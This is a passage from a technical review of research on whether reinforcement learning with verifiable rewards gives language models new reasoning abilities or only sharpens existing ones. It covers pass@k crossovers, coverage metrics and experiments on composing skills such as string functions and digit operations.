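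Yue and colleagues also trained a 7B model themselves, using six RL algorithms. During training, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The algorithms performed similarly. With each of them, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so RL could still have raised pass@1 a lot just by making solutions the base model already samples more likely. Part of the loss at high k came from reduced variety in the trained model's output. But when the researchers raised its temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its results at high k improved only slightly and remained worse than the base model's.

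### How two curves can cross

Two problems are enough to produce a crossover. Suppose the base model solves the first with probability 0.30 per try and the second with probability 0.02. After training, the rates are 0.90 and 0. The chance of at least one success in 256 tries is 1 − (1 − p)^256, which gives:

| Model and number of tries | First problem | Second problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
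| Base, 1 try | 0.300 | 0.020 | 0.160 |
| Trained, 1 try | 0.900 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Base, 256 tries | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| Trained, 256 tries | 1.000 | 0 | 0.500 |

Training nearly triples pass@1 but halves pass@256, and the base model scores higher from k = 7 onward. The gain on the first problem makes no difference at high k because the base model also solves that problem when given many tries. The loss on the second problem hardly affects pass@1 because the base model rarely solved it in a single try.

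Real models changed in much the same way. Yue and colleagues found that RLVR increased both the number of Minerva problems that the 7B model solved almost every time and the number it never solved, while reducing the number it solved occasionally. On the AIME, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve.

### Checking the base model's reasoning

A base model might reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its tries. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one answer with sound reasoning for 24 of its 25 such problems. The same was true of 23 of the trained model's 25. On the AIME, it was true of 5 of the base model's 6 clear cases and 4 of the trained model's 6. Luck therefore doesn't explain most of the base model's successes on these problems, but the sample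 is small, and only a dozen cases come from the AIME, where the dispute matters more.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained model's solutions were improbable under the base model. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is lower for text the model assigns higher probability. For two AIME problems, they sampled 16 answers per problem from each model. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers was about the same as on the most predictable of its own answers. They conclude that the base model already contained these reasoning paths.

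Two problems are very few to support that conclusion. Perplexity also averages over the whole answer, so an answer with ordinary perplexity can still contain a step that the base model almost never takes. For example, if a 1,000-token answer has a perplexity of 1.20, replacing one crucial token with one that the base model would choose once in 10,000 tries raises the perplexity only to about 1.21.

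Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, and the distilled model's curve was well above the base model's throughout. Wu and colleagues later made a closer comparison by training the same model on the same problems with SFT and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% with one try and SFT scored 36.0%. With 256 tries, SFT reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%. The SFT model learned from solutions it had not written itself, which is the decisive difference according to the sharpening view.

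### The limit of a model's own samples

The theoretical case for sharpening is that RLVR can reward only answers the model samples. Wu and colleagues show how loose this limit can be.

Suppose the correct answers to a problem have a combined probability of c. An idealised update multiplies the weight of every correct answer by the same factor w, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability of success is

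wc / (1 − c + wc)

If c is exactly 0, it stays at 0 however large w is. But if c is 1 in 10,000 and w is 1,000, the success rate rises to about 9%, and the model goes from probably failing the problem in 256 tries to almost certainly solving it. A language model gives every finite answer some probability, so c is never exactly 0. This ideal update never lowers the success rate on any problem, so it could not produce a crossover.

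Something in actual training must therefore cause the losses. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes them to small samples combined with shared weights. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a run that samples 8 answers per problem on each of 20 passes over the data has about an 85% chance of never producing a correct answer to it. GRPO gets no training signal from a problem while every sampled answer is wrong, but updates on other problems still change the shared weights, and may make the correct answer even rarer before training ever samples it.

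Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO three times on competition problems. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to an average of 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, a change about as large as the variation between runs. On the easier MATH500, pass@256 rose by a point, so a crossover doesn't always happen. From a separate set of 3,000 problems, Zhou selected those that the base model solved in fewer than 10% of tries but had a reasonable chance of solving at least once in 256. On these, GRPO lowered pass@256 by 39 points. This large drop is consistent with the small one on Omni-MATH only if such problems are rare in Omni-MATH or if gains on other problems offset most of the losses.

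Most of this loss was avoidable. For problems the base model had failed in all eight attempts, Zhou replaced the GRPO update with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Pass@256 on Omni-MATH then averaged 73.0%, above the base model's score, and pass@1 rose further, to 29.0%.

Training on one problem may also strengthen a step that another problem needs, because a neural network uses the same weights for both. The argument about unsampled answers would be conclusive if the model instead stored a separate list of answers for each problem.

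### Problems gained and problems lost

An average score can't show whether training made any new problems solvable, because losses on other problems may cancel out the gains. Wu and colleagues therefore recorded which models solved each question at least once, drawing between 1,024 and 16,384 answers per question in most tests. One of the trained models was the second version of ProRL, which was trained from a small distilled model with an unusually long RL run. Of 3,404 questions, ProRL and its starting model both solved 2,388, and neither solved 793. Only ProRL solved another 48, and only the starting model solved the remaining 175.

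Losses outnumbered gains in all eight models that Wu and colleagues examined, though sometimes not by much. One 14B model gained 16 questions and lost 23, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Some of the changes are noise, since a question that a model solves once in several thousand tries may be counted as either solved or unsolved. But chance would produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, so it can't explain 48 gains against 175 losses.

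Individual tasks gave every possible result:

- On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of the questions in one try and its starting model 12%, but both solved all of them with 2,048 tries.
- On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one try and trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024.
- On boxnet, a planning puzzle, ProRL still led by 49% to 35% after 16,384 tries.

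The first case is sharpening, and the second is the crossover that Yue and colleagues described. In the third, RL produced an advantage that the starting model could not match with any number of samples the researchers tried. Of the 48 questions gained, 39 were outside mathematics. This suggests that the starting model had less room to improve in mathematics because it had already trained heavily on it.

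### Guessing and reliability

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, object that pass@k at large k rewards guessing. In one example, they use a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. The base model solved all of them given 8,192 tries. Someone picking among the 30 values at random would have a 99.98% chance of solving any one of these problems within 256 tries.

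They propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its tries. In the two-problem example above, the base model covers both problems at τ = 0.01 and the trained model covers one. At τ = 0.2 each covers one, and at τ = 0.8 only the trained model covers any. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

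pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

The weights are equal for k = 1. For k = 256, more than 99% of the weight is on thresholds below 0.02, so pass@256 depends almost entirely on whether a model solves a problem at least occasionally.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five kinds of mathematics problem from OMEGA, a set of computer-generated tasks, and tested it on variants of the training problems. KL-Cov is an RL method designed to preserve variety in a model's outputs.

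| Model | pass@1 | Problems solved in at least 20% of tries | Problems solved in at least 80% of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| After GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| After KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

On the probability problems, the starting model beat the trained ones only at thresholds below about 0.01, and its coverage had collapsed by the time the threshold reached 0.025. A user who can't check hundreds of answers would get very little from successes that rare.

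This objection weakens the evidence from crossovers on tests with few possible answers, but not on other tests. Yue and colleagues also found crossovers in programming, where a guess will almost never pass a full set of unit tests. Cover@τ also cannot show that a trained model has a new ability, because sharpening would raise it too. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 15% to 85%, the problem newly counts as covered at τ = 0.2.

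### Overtraining and the use of failed groups

Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but argue that the fall hides real gains. If one of eight training answers to a problem is correct, the natural estimate of the success rate is 1/8, which puts pass@256 within about 10^−15 of 1. Further training on that problem may improve pass@1, but it can barely raise pass@256, and it can narrow the range of answers the model gives to other problems. Only problems with no correct training answers offer much room to improve pass@256.

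To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes. Most of the benefit came early. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, in 64% of the groups of eight answers, at least seven were correct, so most of the computation went to problems that the model had nearly mastered.

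Yuan and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the number of problems the model could no longer solve kept growing and eventually exceeded the number it had gained. The researchers also checked how easily chance could make a problem look newly solvable. If a model's success rate on a problem has not changed and it succeeds once in two rounds of 256 attempts, that success is equally likely to fall in either round, so a single new success does not show that the model has improved. If it succeeds five times, all five successes would fall in the second round only about 3% of the time.

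In a more direct experiment, training used only groups with no correct answer, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on both of the harder tests. Training only on groups with more correct answers tended to lower pass@256, with larger drops at higher success rates.

This is possible because Yuan and colleagues scored each wrong answer −1 and did not subtract the group average. Standard GRPO does subtract it, so a group of failures gives no signal. Under their rule, every failure lowers the probability of the answer the model just gave. Because probabilities add up to 1, the total probability of the other answers must rise.

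For example, suppose a model has three possible answers and gives one wrong answer with probability 0.90, another wrong answer with probability 0.09 and the right answer with probability 0.01. It samples the first and receives a reward of −1. In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) derive how this changes the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. With a step size of 1, the score of the sampled answer falls by 1 minus its probability, which is 0.10. Each other score rises by its answer's probability, 0.09 or 0.01. The new probabilities are about 0.882, 0.107 and 0.0109, so the right answer is now about 9% more likely, although the model never sampled it.

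The second wrong answer gained even more probability, so the model will have to sample it and be penalized for it too. Negative updates help only if the model still gives the right answer some probability after the popular wrong ones have been suppressed. The groups are also only a rough guide to which problems are out of reach. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 tries, yet all eight attempts in a group will fail 66% of the time.

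Yuan and colleagues then built a training method that gives most weight to groups with no successes, less to those with one to three, and none to the rest. Its pass@256 matched or slightly exceeded the base model's on three tests and rose from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, where GRPO's fell to 46.7%. The AIME gain is three problems out of 30, and each method had only one training run. The method's pass@1 was also somewhat lower than GRPO's, for example 37.1% against 39.6% on OlympiadBench. Still, together with Zhou's experiment, the result shows that RLVR does not have to lower pass@256, and that whether it does depends on how the developer allocates the updates.

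### Shrinkage first, expansion later

Yao and colleagues suggest that the two camps are each right about a different stage of training. In their analysis, the expected change in a token's score is proportional to the token's current probability. Early on, the model mostly samples familiar tokens, so training strengthens those that work fairly well and barely changes a rare but better one. The model may become able to solve fewer problems during this stage. As the familiar token's probability approaches 1, its growth slows. If the model then happens to sample the better token, that token receives a higher reward than the group average, and its probability rises while the familiar token's falls. This can expand the set of problems the model solves.

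The second stage occurs only if a familiar approach still fails some of the time. Once that approach always succeeds on a problem, every answer gets the same reward, so GRPO no longer reinforces any answer over the others. Yao and colleagues demonstrate the two stages in a toy model with a handful of possible actions, which shows that the mechanism can work but not that it is common in language models.

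Real training runs have so far shown a different order. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, newly solvable problems appeared early and losses built up later. Wu and colleagues followed a DAPO run on a 1.5B model for 300 steps. On both the 2025 AIME and Minerva, pass@256 rose above its starting value by one problem partway through, then ended below it. On OlympiadBench, it fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. These runs may have been too short to reach the second stage, but ProRL trained for much longer and also lost more questions than it gained. Longer training with the same method therefore does not reliably bring expansion, even if it sometimes does on particular tasks.

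### Later evidence for sharpening

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, always choosing its most probable token, got wrong before RL and right afterwards. They then sampled the pre-RL model 64 times on each problem, and it solved all 29 at least once.

That result fits sharpening well, but the test was easy to pass. The original model's most probable answer to each of these problems was wrong, yet it solved them in 23.5% of single tries on average, and solved 78% of them within eight tries. A wrong most probable answer is therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't solve a problem. Problems that a model fails hundreds of times in a row would be a stronger test, but few school word problems are that hard.

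Du and colleagues also examined the internal features of a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and found that RL had mainly strengthened those connected with layout, such as breaks between steps and the markers around formulas. When they added these features to the pre-RL model's activity as it wrote, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after RL. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so a large part of the early gain came from presenting answers in a form that the grader could read. After 2,000 further training steps, however, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved the reasoning somewhat.

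Mathematics and programming are both common in pretraining data, which might explain why base models do so well on them. Agentic tasks, in which a model calls tools and reacts to the results over many turns, should be less familiar. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three agentic tests. The models came from the Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families, and each attempted every task up to 128 times.

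With repeated tries, the 31B Gemma 4 base model also overtook its post-trained version on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model must find and buy a suitable product. The base model solved over 85% of the tasks at least once, compared with 56% for the post-trained version. After post-training, the share of tasks the model solved every time rose from 0% to 26.0%, but the share it never solved also rose, from 12.4% to 44.0%. Larger base models overtook their post-trained versions in fewer tries. The 31B model did so after about three, while the 4B model had not done so after 128.

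Oh and colleagues summarise the loss in a single number, the sharpening tax. For each model they compute

S(K) = the average of (pass@K − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1) over k = 1, …, K − 1

which measures how much the model benefits from extra tries, and they subtract the post-trained model's value from the base model's. At 128 tries the tax was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and test.

This does not mean that there were 36 crossovers, because the tax can be positive without one. Suppose a base model solves every task 30% of the time and its trained version 90% of the time. The trained model is ahead at every k, but it gains less from retries because it usually succeeds on the first try. S(128) is about 0.026 for the base model and 0.009 for the trained one, so the tax is positive.

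The conditions also favoured the base models in some ways. The base models ran with a special prompt and a more forgiving tool-call parser, which raised their average pass@32 on one of the tests from 15% to 49%. The post-trained models used each test's standard set-up, because the special one made them worse. Oh and colleagues also switched off the post-trained models' thinking mode in the main comparison, which removed some of what post-training had taught them. The models' developers have not fully disclosed their training methods, so the losses may come from SFT or preference training as much as from RL.

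A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids most of these problems. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PPO on two grid puzzles, five times each. In Sokoban, average pass@1 rose from 20.7% to 46.5% and pass@128 fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. In FrozenLake, pass@1 rose from 26.3% to 63.7% and pass@128 fell from 89.1% to 74.1%. When they raised the sampling temperature during training on puzzles the model kept failing and lowered it on easy ones, pass@128 recovered to 69.7% in Sokoban and 80.0% in FrozenLake, and pass@1 also improved. RL by itself can therefore narrow the range of problems an agent solves, and better exploration during training prevents some of the loss.

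### What a crossover proves

If a trained model were at least as likely as its base model to solve every problem, its pass@k would be at least as high at every k. A crossover too large to be sampling noise, on a test that guessing can't pass, therefore proves that training made the model less likely to solve some problems. The model may still be able to solve them. If the trained model in the two-problem example solved the second problem once in 1,000 tries instead of never, it would still be far behind the base model at 256 tries but would nearly catch up by 10,000.

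A crossover also doesn't prove that training added nothing. ProRL did worse overall than its starting model, but it solved 48 questions that the starting model had failed in a thousand or more tries. An average over the test set would not show these gains.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, makes the stronger claim that RLVR can't widen the range of problems a model solves and can only trade success on some problems for success on others. The proof treats a model as a mixture of strategies shared across all problems, and training changes how often the model uses each one. Using one strategy more often means using another less, so if each strategy is the only one that can solve certain problems, the model's success rate must fall on some problem. A crossover follows if the hardest problems also depend entirely on strategies that do worse than average overall.

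The theorem is correct under these assumptions, but its conclusion depends heavily on them. They fix each strategy's success rate on each problem, which rules out training that improves a strategy or creates a new one. They also require every strategy to be indispensable for some problem. If a model uses some of its tries on an approach that solves nothing, training can move that probability to useful approaches without lowering the success rate on any problem. Base models that fail most of the time probably have many such approaches. Liu also shows that a crossover need not occur when one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, or when the hardest problems have a successful backup strategy.

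The absence of a crossover is equally inconclusive, because the base model may overtake at a larger k than anyone has tried, and Liu proves that two curves can cross any number of times. Individual problems that the base model fails across a very large number of samples, but the trained model solves often, are better evidence for a new ability. After 8,192 failures in a row, the base model's true success rate is below 0.04% with 95% confidence. If the trained model solves the same problem in a fifth of its tries, training has made success at least 500 times more likely.

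## Learning to combine skills the model already has

Evidence of that kind is hard to get from competition mathematics, because nobody knows which solutions a base model saw in pretraining. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the Yuan and colleagues who studied overtraining) avoided this problem by inventing new skills. They taught a model 25 string operations one at a time, then used RL to train it on pairs of operations. Afterwards it solved many chains of three and four operations, which it had rarely solved before. Some similar experiments have since found no such gain. The result seems to depend on whether the model ever completes a combination by itself before RL begins.

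### Single functions first, then pairs

Yuan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 25 short Python functions. Each function is a primitive skill, meaning a single operation that a longer solution combines with others. The functions have meaningless names, so a model can't guess what they do. One of them, func_16, reduces any run of identical characters to a single character. Another, func_15, puts each character between the marks « and ». If f is func_16 and g is func_15, then for the string "aab":

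- f("aab") = "ab", so g(f("aab")) = "«a»«b»";
- g("aab") = "«a»«a»«b»", so f(g("aab")) = "«a»«a»«b»".

In the second case, f changes nothing because g has separated the two a's. To get both cases right, a model has to apply the inner function first, then apply the outer function to the resulting string.

In the first stage of training, the model was given a function's code and worked out its output for various inputs. Yuan and colleagues kept the correct answers and fine-tuned the model on them with the code removed from the prompt, so it had to memorise what each function did. This stage covered all 25 functions, but each problem used only one.

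In the second stage, the prompts gave only the functions' names. The researchers used GRPO to train one copy of the model on single functions, another on pairs, and a third on a mixture of the two. They rewarded each copy for producing the correct final string and gave it no worked examples. They used one group of functions for RL and another for the tests, so the model had already learned every function in a test problem but had never been trained to combine any of them.

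### Results on longer chains and on another task

RL on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90%, but its accuracy stayed below 25% on combinations of two functions and close to zero on longer ones. If combining functions added no errors, the model would have solved about 81% of the two-function problems. So gaps in its knowledge of the functions were not the main obstacle.

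RL on pairs of functions raised accuracy on new pairs to 64%. Although no training problem had more than two functions, accuracy also rose from about 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) on the same training pairs did far worse, reaching 15% on pairs and never exceeding 2.6% on chains of three. This may be partly because RL, unlike RFT, also makes failed answers less likely, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* also found that RFT improved early and then levelled off.

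The model also made different kinds of mistakes after RL on pairs. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify its answers to chains of three functions. Before the training, the model mostly failed by ignoring the nesting and working out only one function, or by misreading how the functions fitted together. Afterwards it never ignored the nesting, and it most often failed by making an error in carrying out a single function.

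Given enough tries, the starting model nearly caught up with the trained model on single functions and pairs, as Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics. On chains of five, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one try to about 25 points with 1,024. This growth is weak evidence by itself, because the gap in pass@k widens at first whenever one model is better and both usually fail. The starting model's results on the longest chains matter more, because it still solved almost none of them after a thousand tries. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found only sharpening because they used problems that base models could already solve with enough tries.

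To test whether the ability carried over to another task, they used Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into a formula that equals a target. They fine-tuned a model on the string functions and the basics of Countdown, then trained it with RL on string problems only.

| Training | Countdown with three numbers |
|---|---|
| Basics of both tasks, no RL | about 17% |
| The same, then RL on single string functions | about 20% |
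| The same, then RL on single functions and pairs | 35% |

The model that had practised pairs solved about 6% of Countdown problems with four numbers, and the others solved almost none. A model given the same RL but no earlier training on Countdown failed completely, so the practice on strings helped only when the model already had the basic skills. These figures are average accuracy per try, so some or all of the gain could come from sharpening.

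### Where combining did not emerge

In most other experiments, too, practice on separate skills was not enough to teach models to combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models to update data structures such as arrays and search trees. RL on single insertions and deletions gave little or no improvement on mixed sequences of them. RL on the sequences did improve performance on sequences, and it worked about as well on single operations as training on those alone. He and colleagues say single-operation training falls short because an early error spoils every later step, and because the intermediate states in a long sequence can look unlike anything in single-step practice.

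*OMEGA* (2025), which supplied the computer-generated mathematics problems that Dragoi and colleagues used, reported a similar result. After RL, models often scored above 69% on each of two skills but almost always failed when a problem needed both. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded combining skills.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports an exception. A model was trained with RL to write programs that simulate bouncing objects, where each program had one feature, such as gravity or a moving box. The model could then write programs with several features, which it had almost never managed before. The paper attributes this to how skills combine in code, where it can mean merging two modules, whereas a mathematics problem may require a new line of reasoning.

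RL on combinations can also fail. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic in which arbitrary symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10. They then applied RL to chains of three to five problems. The model did not improve, although it could solve the single problems. When the fine-tuning had also included chains of two, RL produced large gains on the longer chains. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with the result on string functions.

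*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports the most negative result. Its models saw examples of coloured grids before and after a change, and had to write a program that produced the change using a set of 119 basic operations. When models had been fine-tuned only on one-step programs, GRPO left their success rate on two-step programs at 0%. Fine-tuning on two-step examples worked only if no single operation gave the same result. For instance, mirroring a grid both vertically and horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. An 8B model fine-tuned on examples without such shortcuts solved 18.3% of two-step problems within 64 tries, compared with 0.6% when the examples had them. Adding GRPO raised success by 2.1 percentage points at 64 tries and made no difference at 256 or more. It did not help with programs of three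 or four steps.

### Two operations on five-digit strings

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested when RL can teach a model to combine skills. The experiment has only two operations. F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and then applying G gives 12134. Applying G before F gives 82137 instead. Each problem asks for two to four operations, including at least one F and one G, and an answer earns a reward only if every intermediate string is correct.

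Qu prepared several versions of three small models: Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Some versions trained only on F, and others trained on F and G separately. Some of each kind also trained on 100 or 300 worked examples combining F and G. Every version then went through the same RL, with 150 GRPO updates and three random seeds. The table shows selected results on 150 held-out problems, with 64 attempts at each.

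| Model | Training before RL | pass@1 before → after RL | pass@64 before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | F only, 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 3.3% → 37.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G, 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G, 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | F and G | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |
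| Qwen2.5-1.5B | F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | F and G, 100 combinations | 4.6% → 31.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |

After practising F and G separately, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly, but none produced a correct solution in 9,600 attempts at the held-out problems. Both Qwen models still solved none after RL. Adding 100 worked examples that combined F and G was enough for RL to help, because the models then produced a few correct solutions for it to reinforce. With 300 of these examples, Qwen3 already solved most problems before RL, which then mainly made it more reliable.

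Gemma went from 0% to 47.6% without any worked examples of combined skills. Qu found in the training logs that, before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. Those rare successes gave GRPO something to reinforce. Qu concludes that success on held-out problems can understate what a model can reach during training.

The held-out test was also too small to detect such rare successes reliably. If the model can solve 6 problems in 2,000, the chance that a random set of 150 contains none of them is about 64%. Gemma's score of zero was therefore the most likely result even if the held-out problems were no harder than the training ones. To predict whether RL will get started, a developer would do better to sample from the training problems, with about as many tries as the RL run will make. But Qu found this explanation only after seeing the result, and gives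 the count only for Gemma. Matching counts from the two Qwen models would strengthen the explanation.

The same explanation may account for the conflicting results of Yuan and colleagues and Krishnamurthy and colleagues. The Llama model could already solve many pairs of string functions with repeated tries, so RL on pairs had successes to reinforce from the start. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began RL on chains of three to five with a model that had never seen even a chain of two, so there may have been no successes to reinforce.

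### Three regimes and how to measure them

Qu generalises this into two measurements of a model before RL. One is full-solution support, which is effective support for complete correct solutions. The other is primitive coverage, which means how reliably it carries out each step when somebody sets the step up for it. Together they define three regimes:

| Regime | Complete solutions before RL | Single steps | What Qu expects or recommends |
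|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Within reach | Reliable | RL works, mostly by making known solutions more frequent |
| Composition-limited | Rare or absent | Reliable | RL works if it finds some successes; otherwise, worked combinations, easier problems first or rewards for intermediate steps |
| Acquisition-limited | Rare or absent | At least one unreliable | Supervised training on the missing skill before or alongside RL |

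A model might also seem to solve whole problems while failing the individual steps. Qu treats this as a sign of faulty measurement. The model may be using a shortcut, or a different method from the one the test assumes.

The boundaries depend on the problems as well as the model. Qu gives the experiment by Yuan and colleagues as an example of the composition-limited regime. That fits the longer chains in their tests, but their RL used pairs, many of which the model could already solve in repeated tries. By Qu's definitions, those training problems are closer to amplification. RL made the model reliable on pairs, and the model could then solve longer chains. Similarly, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* that RL builds a new skill for combining memorised facts with facts in the prompt, if the model has first learned to use each source separately.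 But a model with only the separate skills already answered between 24% and 35% of the combined questions before RL, so part of the later gain was probably amplification.

Qu's procedure for deciding which regime a model is in starts with reference solutions from people, stronger models or a program, which somebody checks and divides into steps. The developer then samples the base model many times on the full problems, estimates pass@k at the largest k the compute budget allows, and reads some of the successful answers to rule out guessing. The model also attempts each step alone, with the correct intermediate result and the required operation in the prompt. Primitive coverage is the lowest success rate among the steps, since one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution. If a model gets three steps right 99%, 95% and 40% of the time, its coverage is 40%. The developer has to set the thresholds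 between regimes before post-training begins, and Qu offers no principled way to choose them.

A *handoff curve* helps to locate the difficulty. The model receives the first t steps of a correct solution and tries to finish it. If H(t) is its success rate, the composition gap is

G(t) = H(t) − H(0)

Suppose a model solves a four-step problem 1% of the time on its own, but 73% of the time when given the first step. That 72-point gap means almost all the difficulty is in finding the first step. A smaller gap is harder to interpret, because even a model that has no trouble combining steps does better when fewer remain. For example, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves the whole problem 66% of the time with no help, 73% with one step supplied, and 81% with two.

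Qu admits that primitive coverage has not yet been shown to predict the outcome of RL better than full-solution support alone. In the string experiment, primitive coverage could be misleading. The Qwen3 model that had practised only F and then seen 300 combinations scored zero on G alone, yet RL raised its pass@1 to 17.2%, while the version with perfect scores on both operations did not improve. The first model could evidently use G within a chain but not in an isolated test. Practising single operations still helped somewhat. With the same 100 combinations, models that had practised both operations solved between 7% and 63% of the held-out problems at least once before RL, while those that had practised only F solved none.

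### Whether a combination counts as a new skill

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a reasoning strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities, and their result meets that definition. It also meets the stricter test of effective support, at least for the longest chains, since the starting model hardly ever solved these in a thousand tries. The skill was fairly general, because the model could apply it to functions it had never practised combining and to chains longer than any in training. A combination of familiar steps can still be new, just as a mathematical proof can be new even if every inference in it is standard.

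Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, provide some support for this view. A model that solves longer chains may only be repeating a familiar routine more times, so they looked at the structure of solutions in Countdown. Each formula has a tree shape that shows which numbers it combines first. After RL, models could handle both more numbers and tree shapes that had not appeared in training. They learned shallow, balanced shapes first and still had more trouble with some lopsided shapes than with others of the same depth.

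Improvement in individual skills can produce a larger gain on questions that combine them, even if the model hasn't learned anything new about combining. *TimeThink* (2026) reports that RL on questions about time series raised accuracy by 0.10 on individual skills and by 0.18 on one set of questions that combined them. It infers that the model must have learned to combine skills, since better individual skills alone could not produce the larger gain. But if a question needs two skills and each improves from 0.85 to 0.95, success on both rises from about 0.72 to 0.90, which is also a gain of 0.18. The string functions are better evidence for a separate combining skill, because RL on single functions brought their accuracy to 90% and the model still failed most pairs.

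However, the Llama model had probably seen many nested function calls in pretraining. The first stage of training then used only single functions, and afterwards the model's most common mistake was to treat a nested problem as a single one. Similarly, the card-game models of Lin and colleagues ignored the part of the prompt that had never changed. RL may have restored an ability the model already had by breaking a habit that the first stage created. But if that were the whole explanation, RFT on pairs should have broken the habit too, and the model trained that way still mostly ignored the nesting. A direct test would be to give the original model the code for two functions and see how well it handles them nested.

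The string problems also tell the model which functions to apply and in what order, so it only has to carry out the combination. In Ma and Anand's task, the model has to find the combination itself, and 119 operations allow up to 14,161 ordered pairs and almost 1.7 million ordered triples. This difference may explain why RL extended the chains in the string experiment but not in Ma and Anand's. Countdown does require some search, so the transfer to it suggests that the model learned more than how to read nested brackets, though the gain with four numbers was small.

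Venhoff and colleagues conclude in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* that RL mainly teaches a model when to use what it already has. The results on string functions are compatible with this. Whether a new combination of known operations counts as a new skill is partly a matter of definition, but the practical limit is clearer. When problems required a different kind of solution rather than a new combination of practised skills, success after RL stayed near zero in most *OMEGA* settings and on the bouncing-object programs in *RL Grokking Recipe*.

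## New solution steps in a grammar where every step can be checked

The string-function experiment left a doubt, because the Llama model had probably seen nested function calls in pretraining. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Azwar Abdulsalam, Nishil Patel and Andrew Saxe, July 2026, revised November) avoided this problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on data generated by known rules. After RL, the model solved problems within 16 tries that it had failed to solve in 1,024 tries before RL. It used valid shortcuts that had never appeared as single steps in its pretraining data. However, the problems were hard because answer length was limited, so the experiment is better evidence that RL produced new steps than that it made new problems solvable.

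### The grammar and the task

The grammar has 20 letters, a to t. Each letter can turn into one to three strings of two to six letters, and no string belongs to more than one letter. Replacing a letter with one of its strings is an expansion, and replacing a string with its letter is a contraction. In the paper's example grammar, a can become qs, q can become nd, and s can become iq. One chain of expansions is therefore

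a → qs → nds → ndiq

and contractions lead back:

ndiq → qiq → qs → a

The model writes each step on its own line, with the word before the step, the position and rule, and the word after it. Because the rules are known, a program can check every line.

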